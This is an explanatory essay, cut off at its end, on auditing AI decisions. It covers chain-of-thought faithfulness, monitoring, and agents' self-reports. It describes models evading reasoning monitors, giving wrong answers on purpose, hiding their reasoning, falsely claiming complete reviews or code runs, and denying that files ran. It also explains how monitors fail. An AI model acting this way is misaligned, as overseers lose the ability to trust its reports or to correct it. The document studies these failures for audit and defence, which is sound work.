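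Other models disclose hints much more often. Jia and colleagues found that, on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the influence of a hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. These studies use language models to judge whether the reasoning discloses the hint, and the judges make mistakes. The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, so small differences between disclosure rates mean little.

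The disclosure rate determines how much the manager can infer from the assistant's silence about the memo. Suppose the manager initially thinks it equally likely that the memo did or didn't change the decision, and that the assistant never mentions a memo that had no effect. If the assistant discloses 25% of the influences that change its decisions, its silence only lowers the probability that the memo changed the decision from 50% to 43%. If it discloses 89%, the probability falls to 10%.

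Newer models can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a September 2026 test on health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain-of-thought gave what looked like an independent rationale, even when Astra wrote at length. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final message, because either one may contain an admission the other lacks.

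### What hint tests measure

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests its claim that an omitted hint can be a sign of compression rather than unfaithfulness. If so, the hint should turn up when the model writes its reasoning several times. Google's gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor hint in at least one of 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. The other two models did so in less than 50% of cases, and extra attempts had little effect for the metadata and black-squares hints.

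The figure for 16 attempts is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

The manager has one chain-of-thought from 7 April, so the rate for a single attempt applies. Still, the result suggests that the shop could easily look for leads by having the assistant reason about the stored input 16 times and searching the texts for the memo. A mention wouldn't prove that the memo had an influence, but it would be a good reason to run the more laborious test of removing the memo.

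The paper is right that a hint test measures whether a model discloses one influence, which the researchers chose and which may be very different from the influences in ordinary use. A model that hides the influence of a professor's opinion might still describe its algebra accurately, and one that always discloses hints might give a false account of its addition, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying digits. For the refund, though, the manager wants to know whether the model discloses one specific influence, so a hint test built from staff memos would be more useful to the shop than a general faithfulness score.

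### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning instead of the prompt and checked whether the answer changed. Their tests could look like this for the refund:

| Change to the reasoning | In the refund | What an unchanged decision suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop it early | End after "34 days have passed" and ask for the decision | The model didn't need the later steps |
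| Replace it with filler | Put "..." in place of the whole text | The model didn't need the text |
| Insert a mistake | Change 34 days to 94 | The model ignored or corrected the number |
| Paraphrase it | Reword every sentence | The exact wording carried no hidden information |

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of this kind raised doubts about faithfulness, especially for larger models. This makes sense if larger models can do more of the reasoning within a single pass. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also inserts errors, concludes that the reasoning's causal role depends on the task's difficulty.

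These tests often give different results from hint tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took reasoning that did not mention a hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and for one Llama model it changed in 60%. Both results can be true of the same text, because a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning omits the hint.

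The result of inserting a mistake is hard to interpret. If the assistant still approves after someone changes 34 to 94, it may have ignored the text, or it may have checked the text against the date tool's result and corrected the error. Boman recommends comparing results from the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning inserted by the researcher, a slightly corrupted version, and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text shows how much of the effect comes merely from having more tokens to compute with.

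Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend using several tests because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then justify it, which hint tests can reveal. It may need the extra forward passes that come with writing out its reasoning, even though the words don't reflect what those passes compute. Changing the text helps detect this. Or it may encode information in its choice of words (steganography). Paraphrasing the reasoning would destroy the code, so a resulting drop in performance would be a warning sign.

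### Measuring the two paths

A hint test needs a new hint for each kind of task. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task, so they defined three properties using the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). Reasoning is sufficient if one can predict A from C, complete if P adds almost no information about A once C is known, and necessary if changing C would change A.

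One way to estimate the last two is to block part of what the model reads as it produces the answer. The result is a set of answer probabilities $q$, which they compare with the normal probabilities $p$ using the KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

This is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the probabilities move apart. For the refund, invented results could be:

| What the model can read when it answers | Approve | Refuse | Divergence from normal |
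| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and reasoning (normal) | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 60% | 40% | 0.23 |
| Prompt only | 85% | 15% | 0.01 |

Blocking the prompt matters much more than blocking the reasoning, so this assistant would be deciding mostly by the direct path.

Researchers can also use gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's representation, then compare the prompt's share of the total sensitivity with the reasoning's share. This requires the model's weights, which the shop doesn't have.

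Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints more often than the DeepSeek-derived model, so Jia and colleagues tested whether their measures would also rank it as more faithful. The gradient measures did, and so did a measure of how well another model could predict the answer from the reasoning. The divergence for necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order, and the divergence for completeness was unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. Even for the measures that ranked the models correctly, this is weak evidence, because a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

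Reasoning that conceals the memo's influence can also score well on these measures. Suppose the memo made the assistant write "the item is clearly faulty", and the approval followed from that sentence. The reasoning would then be sufficient, complete and necessary by these definitions, because once C is fixed, the memo has no further effect on the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that hints often affected the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned them. The paper counts this in favour of chain-of-thought, since such reasoning is more than a justification written after the fact. For the manager, it means that a chain-of-thought can determine the decision and still leave out the reason for it. When the shop reruns the assistant without the memo, it should therefore compare the reasoning as well as the approval rate. If the phrase "clearly faulty"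 disappears when the memo is removed, that would show where the memo influenced the reasoning.

### Steps that change the answer

Du and colleagues measure the importance of single reasoning steps. They have the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's "advantage" is the change in the share of runs that reach the original answer. If 60% of the assistant's runs end in approval before it writes "faulty items have 90 days", and 95% do afterwards, the step has an advantage of 0.35.

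The tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on maths problems and mostly with the models' long-reasoning mode switched off. Few steps mattered, and for the smallest model in that mode, only 1.8% clearly changed the odds by more than 10 percentage points.

The important steps were also hard to recognise from the text. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences suggesting that it might have made an error. The first had no effect on the odds, while the second led it to a wrong sign and raised them from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked other models to find the important steps by reading, the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained to do this reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on correct ones. An auditor who tries to identify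 the deciding step by reading a log may well be guessing.

Du and colleagues also applied the method to a hint test. They gave the smallest model, this time with long reasoning on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one important step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The model judged the author not in the wrong 95% of the time with the hint and 37% without it. The hint had often settled the answer before the reasoning began, and in those cases even a sentence that openly mentions the hint does not help produce the answer.

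A low score doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. If the assistant would almost always write "34 days have passed" at that point, writing it barely changes the odds of a refusal, even though a different number might have led to one. The method finds steps that shift the odds, so an auditor who wants to know whether the answer depended on a step still has to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

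### Explanation and monitoring

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought does not explain how a model reached its answer. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) summarises their work as finding that chain-of-thought frequently fails all three of their criteria: soundness, causal relevance and completeness.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) defends a more limited use of reasoning text, describing it as a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. A monitor, usually a second model, can search the text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to disable a safeguard. One revealing sentence is enough, even if the text isn't a full account of the decision. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) adds that a model can't easily leave out the steps of a harmful task when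 it has to write them out to complete the task.

These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Barez and colleagues accept that chain-of-thought is useful for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues also warn against relying on it alone. Both groups can be right about the same model if the harmful task takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing it down, the text is readable, and the monitor can notice the relevant part. The model might then misstate its reasons for hundreds of simple decisions and still reveal a complicated harmful plan in its chain-of-thought.

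The argument from necessity doesn't apply to the refund, because favouring a customer with a large following takes no planning. Monitoring may catch an agent that takes thirty steps to work out how to pay refunds into its own account, but it offers little protection against a slight bias in a simple judgement.

Davies and Bearman describe five linked conditions for monitoring a model's reasoning. The reasoning has to exist and be necessary for complex tasks, be readable, and be faithful. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning has to work better than watching actions alone. They examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that none of the three reports on all five conditions, although at least one company reports on each condition.

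### Evidence from GPT-6 Astra

The boundary between what a model has to write down and what it can do unwritten is moving. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI published the results together with its own:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
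| Instructions about its own reasoning that the model followed (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detected from the reasoning, after OpenAI told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

UK AISI warns that the 30.9 minutes may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data, though even half that would be a large increase.

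The second and third rows measure control over the reasoning text. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A log of that run would contain a chain-of-thought unrelated to the answer. Such control doesn't mean that Astra hides its reasoning unprompted, but it removes one reason to assume that a model can't hide its reasoning.

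OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor even when nobody had asked it to hide anything, mostly because the written reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra was told nothing about monitoring, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra was told that such a monitor was present, but not asked to evade it, it wrote much less, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

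An OpenAI test of Astra supports Emmons and colleagues. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while doing a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary text. However, Astra easily evaded the monitor when giving wrong answers on purpose, which takes little reasoning.

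The cause of the change is unclear. Media reports say that Astra passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it down. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control grew during training and is correlated with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

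Astra may also be an unusual case. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found only a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1 over an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for reasoning length, although it called the newer model's reasoning harder to monitor. The companies use different tests, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

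### Training for faithful reasoning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, training doesn't directly reward honest reasoning. According to *Lie to Me*, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that such training only modestly increased how often models disclosed their use of hints before the gains levelled off.

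Scoring a model's reasoning during training can backfire. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for writing about bad intentions, it may stop writing about them but behave the same way. The log would then mislead anyone who read it, because it would no longer show those intentions.

Jia and colleagues leave the score alone and change how each attempt updates the model's weights. In their most consistent method, only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update, so training concentrates on making the text useful for reaching the answer. They compared it with ordinary training on models of up to 12 billion parameters:

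| Task | After ordinary training | After the changed training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic with a hint that is right 75% of the time | The model followed wrong hints more and more, and seldom mentioned them | It mentioned hints much more often and did better when they were wrong |
| Code repair that a model can fake by storing the expected test results | It often cheated and almost never said so in its reasoning | It still cheated, but disclosed this far more often |
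| Maths without hints in training, tested with wrong hints | It followed some hints, and disclosed them less as training went on | It followed hints about as often, but about 90% of those cases reflected the hint in the reasoning |

The last row is encouraging because the model's training did not include hints. But in two of the three tasks, training improved the record and changed the behaviour little. The better record still helps an audit, since cheating is easy to find when the model discloses it.

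Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models for consistency between their answers to related inputs and their descriptions of their own behaviour. If the assistant says it approved a refund because of a fault, it should refuse the same request when there is no fault. When the description and the behaviour conflict, training can change the description to match, which would give the manager a truthful account of a biased assistant. It can instead change the behaviour, so that the shop's assistant would follow its stated policy.

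*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that each of these methods optimises a particular proxy for faithfulness, and the gains may disappear under a different test. A developer that trains a model on hints should therefore evaluate it with another kind of test, such as editing its reasoning.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The discussion so far has depended on someone having the original text. A provider may withhold it and send the customer a summary, possibly written by a second model. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the original: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

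Suppose the assistant's original reasoning included the sentence "The memo says she has a large following, so a refusal could get attention." A summary might read "Checked the purchase date and the reported fault against the refund policy." This is accurate but omits the one sentence the manager needed. The shop's log would store the summary correctly, and a hash chain would protect it, but the omission happened before the text reached the shop. If a summary doesn't mention the memo, that is weaker evidence that the memo played no part than if the original reasoning doesn't mention it, because either the model or the summariser could have left it out.

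While testing Astra, UK AISI found that OpenAI's interface for users didn't consistently supply even reasoning summaries. OpenAI reports that up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Astra also sometimes writes no reasoning, so an empty field in a log is ambiguous. The harness should record whether the model wrote nothing, the provider withheld the text, or a summary failed to arrive, as far as the provider's reply makes this clear.

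Original reasoning can need interpretation too. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Davies and Bearman cite a report on misbehaving agents in which OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning. This is good practice for any audit record because readers can check the interpretations against the original text.

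Outside evaluators get more access than customers, but not always enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, as the comparison for how often Astra wrote about being tested. Davies and Bearman reviewed the practices of developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They recommend that developers give qualified third parties the unsummarised reasoning, under agreed terms, along with relevant details of the model's architecture. There is some precedent for this, since participants in a pilot by the evaluator METR shared original reasoning from their internal models.

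For the refund, the provider could store the original reasoning and send the shop a hash of it with the summary. The hash would not reveal the reasoning to the shop, but if a dispute arose, the provider could show the text to an auditor, who could use the hash to confirm that it was the text from 7 April. The auditor would then have the model's full chain-of-thought but would still have to test whether the memo affected it.

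## What agents report about their own actions

Finding out whether the memo affected the approval takes an experiment, but some of the assistant's other statements are much easier to check. Suppose its message to the customer ended like this:

> You bought the item 34 days ago. I also looked through your earlier refunds and found no problems.

The execution log shows that the date tool returned 34, so the first sentence is accurate. It has no entry for a search of earlier refunds, so if the log is complete, that search never happened. The manager can check both points by reading the log because actions take place outside the model, where the harness can record them, while the reason for a decision lies in the activations.

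This message reports a search that didn't happen and omits the search that returned the staff memo. An auditor can find false claims by looking for each of the report's claims in the log. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the log and check what the report left out, but any readable report will leave out most of the log.

An agent can also make a false claim about a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) sorts agents' responses to a failed tool into four types. Suppose the date tool had returned unreadable text. An honest assistant would say so and give no number. A hedged response would give a number with a warning, and a fabrication would give one without a warning. In an "unfaithful refusal", the assistant would withhold the number but give a false reason, such as not being allowed to see purchase dates. A check that looked only for invented numbers would miss such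 a refusal.

### Omissions in 5,851 coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omissions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They took the agent's final message as its report and had a language model split it into claims. Simple rules, or a model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

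$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by at least one claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim matches a different action, omission (the share of actions a report leaves out) is 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93. Mean omission over the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven.

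The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could recover. They gave a model only the report and had it list the actions described, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list with F1, which is high only if the listed actions match the log and the list covers most of the log. The mean was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. But suppose the model lists four actions for a 59-action session and gets all four right. F1 is then

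$$\frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} \approx 0.13,$$

close to the study's median of 0.14. A short report gets a low score even if it contains no errors. The omission measure is also hard on short reports, because "I updated all twelve forms" gets credit for only one edit.

Reports left out about as much when the work went well as when it didn't. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A developer therefore can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that something went wrong.

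Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans agents had stated earlier. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its report lists all three steps, it fits the plan better than the log. Their index measures this as

$$\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

where $R$, $P$ and $L$ are the sequences of action types in the report, plan and log, $|R|$ is the length of the report's sequence, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order. Here the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3.

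In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was 0, and reports fitted the plan better than the log in 38.7% of sessions. The index tended to be higher when execution departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that reports drift back towards an abandoned plan. However, some of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be above 0. The drift may well be real, but the correlation of 0.55 probably overstates it.

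### Checking the claims themselves

The same study tried to measure false claims but failed. A model judged whether the log supported each claim that the rules couldn't match, and the researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They found no supporting action for 63 of the claims, but the model had accepted 37 of those. It had rejected only 7 of the 36 claims that they found to be supported. The procedure rated 35.3% of claims in the full dataset unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from that figure.

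In one hand-checked case, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human annotation instead. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another verified the annotations. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. The 37% is a share of reports, so it isn't comparable with the 35.3%, which is a share of claims.

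The team also classified 339 false or unsupported claims from cases where the agent admitted the problem after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. An auditor who only checked the log for a push would have found one and accepted the report. To catch the error, the auditor would also have needed to compare where the push went with what the user had asked for.

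### Files the agents never opened

Developers in SWE-chat chose their own tasks, so it is often unclear what a complete report should have included. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that each require an agent to review 100 to 519 files. The tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release software, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next work period. The prompts ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

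To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of a tool called by the main agent or a subagent. A filename alone did not count. This standard is generous, because an agent that searches for "password" and sees one matching line gets credit for the whole file.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file untouched. A model then judged whether the report of each incomplete run falsely claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. The first two outcomes count as misleading, and together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The table shows five of the twelve models:

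| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim of a full review | Incomplete runs: gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

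Gemini's figures cover only two tasks because it refused the other three. Grok-4.6 rarely made false claims but usually didn't mention the gap, so it would rank as the most honest of the twelve in an audit that counted only false statements. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have reviewed everything.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects in runs where they touched every file, 58.2% where they falsely claimed a full review, and 76.8% where they admitted a gap, though in that last group they had warned the user. Much of the difference comes from what the agents had read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. When an agent falsely claims a full review, the user has no reason to look at the unread files.

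In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. But a user's chance of receiving a misleading report fell from about 46% to 31%, because more of the reviews were complete.

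The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The team chose large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias comparisons between models.

### Claims about running code

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury et al., Transluce, April 2025) describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When challenged, it sometimes defended the claim with invented details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the program. An auditor can show that such a claim is false using only the list of tools the harness gave the model.

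According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training may still have had an effect, since admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having stopped early.

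Agents made the reverse error in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), where they denied that code had run. The researchers gave 15 models a simple data task in a workspace that contained an untrusted file, which wrote a harmless marker to disk if it ran. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change, and the researchers compared this record with the agent's commands.

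The file ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those the agent finished without mentioning the security issue. Three of the other 13 reports denied that the file had run, but the independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those trials. In 10 trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so an auditor who inspected only the final workspace could have missed what had happened.

In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent's recorded text expressed some awareness of the risk before or after the file ran, so the silence wasn't always due to ignorance. The three denials could still be honest mistakes, because a command can run a file that it doesn't name. For the same reason, a harness log that lists only commands might not show that the file ran, so it matters where the recorder is placed.

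### Short reports and misleading ones

One defense of these agents is that a summary is supposed to be short. A developer who wanted all 59 actions could open the log, and a report that listed them would be almost useless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concede that a complete report would be as long as the log.

This is a good objection to the omission figure of 0.906, because the measure gives every action the same weight. Leaving out forty routine file reads counts forty times as much as leaving out one deleted folder. About 1,100 of the 355,942 tool calls in the collection matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share of these that agents report would be a better guide to whether omissions matter.

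The reply doesn't work for OverclaimBench. The user asked the agent to review the whole collection and say what the review covered, so not mentioning any gaps suggests that the agent covered everything. The sentence "I opened 60 of the 100 files" would have corrected that impression. An omission is harmless if the reader would make the same decision after learning about it, but misleading if it leads the reader to a false belief that affects the decision.

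By this standard, the same message can be fine for one reader and misleading for another. The customer loses nothing if the refund message leaves out the call to the date tool. But the manager, reading it to decide whether the assistant follows the policy, could wrongly conclude that the assistant had seen only the purchase date and the fault report. In many organisations the summary is all that anyone reads, so its author should write it for the most demanding likely reader.

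### Tying each claim to a log entry

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists several claims by agents that software can check mechanically, including whether the agent called a particular tool, in what order events happened, and whether a stored value is what the agent says it is. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) generates the list of actions from the log rather than from the agent's summary, and attaches a hash of the recorded call to each item.

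In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness writes a receipt for every tool call and signs it with a key the model can't access. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, and facts such as the number of results. The model cites a receipt for each factual claim, and software compares the claim with the receipt. The refund assistant would have no receipt to cite for its claimed search of earlier refunds.

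Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted responses, 1,200 of which contained planted errors. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. But a planted error such as "5 emails" when the tool returned 3 is much easier to catch than a push to the wrong repository. The receipts also help the shop catch false claims by the model, but they don't protect an auditor from the shop, which holds the signing key and could forge them.

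A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each claim's position in the answer to the exact source passage and to the steps that produced the claim. Software can verify these links exactly, but whether the passage supports the claim is still a judgement. The paper's checker had a false-acceptance rate of 7.3% on 384 test pairs.

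For claims such as "Done", someone or something has to read the report beside the log. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and follows their classification of common errors. They compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims from real reports:

| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims found | 59.7% | 87.0% |
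| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |

This is far better than the judge that accepted 37 of 63 unsupported claims, although the researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The detector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates that file.

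*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software that builds a graph from a recorded session, so that a reviewer can start at an agent's claim and follow links to the commands, files and tests behind it. In one example, an agent reported a single successful test run, but the graph showed two runs that had tested different behaviour. A model infers the links above the level of the raw records, so those links can be wrong. The only evidence for the system is two case studies, which did not measure its effect on reviewers.

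Another option is to train the agent to produce the links itself. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images using tools to name the tool call that supports each sentence. The model also labels the relation as quotation, compression or inference, so a checker can hold a summary to a different standard from a quotation. During training, an answer earns no reward if any of these links fails a check. Over this stage of training, traceability accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.6%, and answer accuracy from 73.6% to 78.2%. The agent still declares these links itself, but checking them against the log makes them more reliable than ordinary citations.

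OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. A confession can alert an auditor to something that isn't obvious from the log, but it is another self-report, so it needs checking too.

Most of these methods start from what the agent reported, so an agent can pass by reporting less. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that omissions can be detected only by comparing the report with a set of records fixed in advance. For a file review, the harness could use the measure from OverclaimBench and add "60 of 100 files opened" below the agent's message, regardless of what the agent wrote.

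Training needs the same precaution because, as Yang, He and colleagues point out, rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one place it had added only the supporting code. A faithful correction would still report the six finished places and flag the unfinished one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know what the agent had finished. The researchers suggest testing any scoring method on overstated, faithful and overcautious reports of the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, and the faithful one should get the highest score for reporting.

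## How provenance records differ from mechanistic interpretability

The refund assistant's chain-of-thought and final message can both misstate why it approved the refund. If the provider had saved every activation from the run on 7 April and given the manager the file, the manager would have a record without this problem, because the activations are the computation.

Suppose the model keeps 8,192 numbers for each token, updates them in each of 80 layers, and processed 1,000 tokens. That one stream of activations contains

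$$8{,}192 \times 80 \times 1{,}000 = 655{,}360{,}000$$

numbers, or about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the intermediate results inside each layer would add more. Every number is accurate and none is missing. The manager could look up token 412 in layer 37 and find that the 5,003rd number is −1.27, but would have no way to tell whether that has anything to do with the customer's following.

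A file of recorded activations may contain nothing new, because the weights and the input determine the activations, and a provider that can replay the run exactly can compute them again. Recording a computation is a different task from understanding it. MYCIN's history tree both recorded the program's reasoning and made it understandable only because people had written its rules in words.

### Features, circuits and patching

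Mechanistic interpretability tries to turn these numbers into an account a person can follow. Researchers first have to choose what to count as a part of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each position. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that this may happen because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

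Many researchers work with features, which are patterns of activation that often match something a person can name, such as Texas. They find these features by training a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neurons using a larger set of units, most of which stay off at any moment. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, of which 235 were active on average at each token. People name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

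A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer.

They tested this by changing the activations during a run. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been present but unused, this swap would have had no effect. Copying activations from one run into another in this way is called activation patching.

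The provider could also patch the refund run. Suppose the model approves the refund with 90% probability given the staff memo and 45% given a mundane memo of the same length. A researcher runs the model with the staff memo but, at one layer and one token position, replaces the activations with those from the mundane run. If the probability of approval falls to 50%, the patch has removed 40 of the 45 percentage points, so most of the memo's effect passes through that place. If the probability doesn't fall, that place may still carry the effect, because the memo could act by two routes that are each sufficient, like the two boat tours. Such parallel routes are common, and even the Dallas circuit has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

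### Attribution graphs

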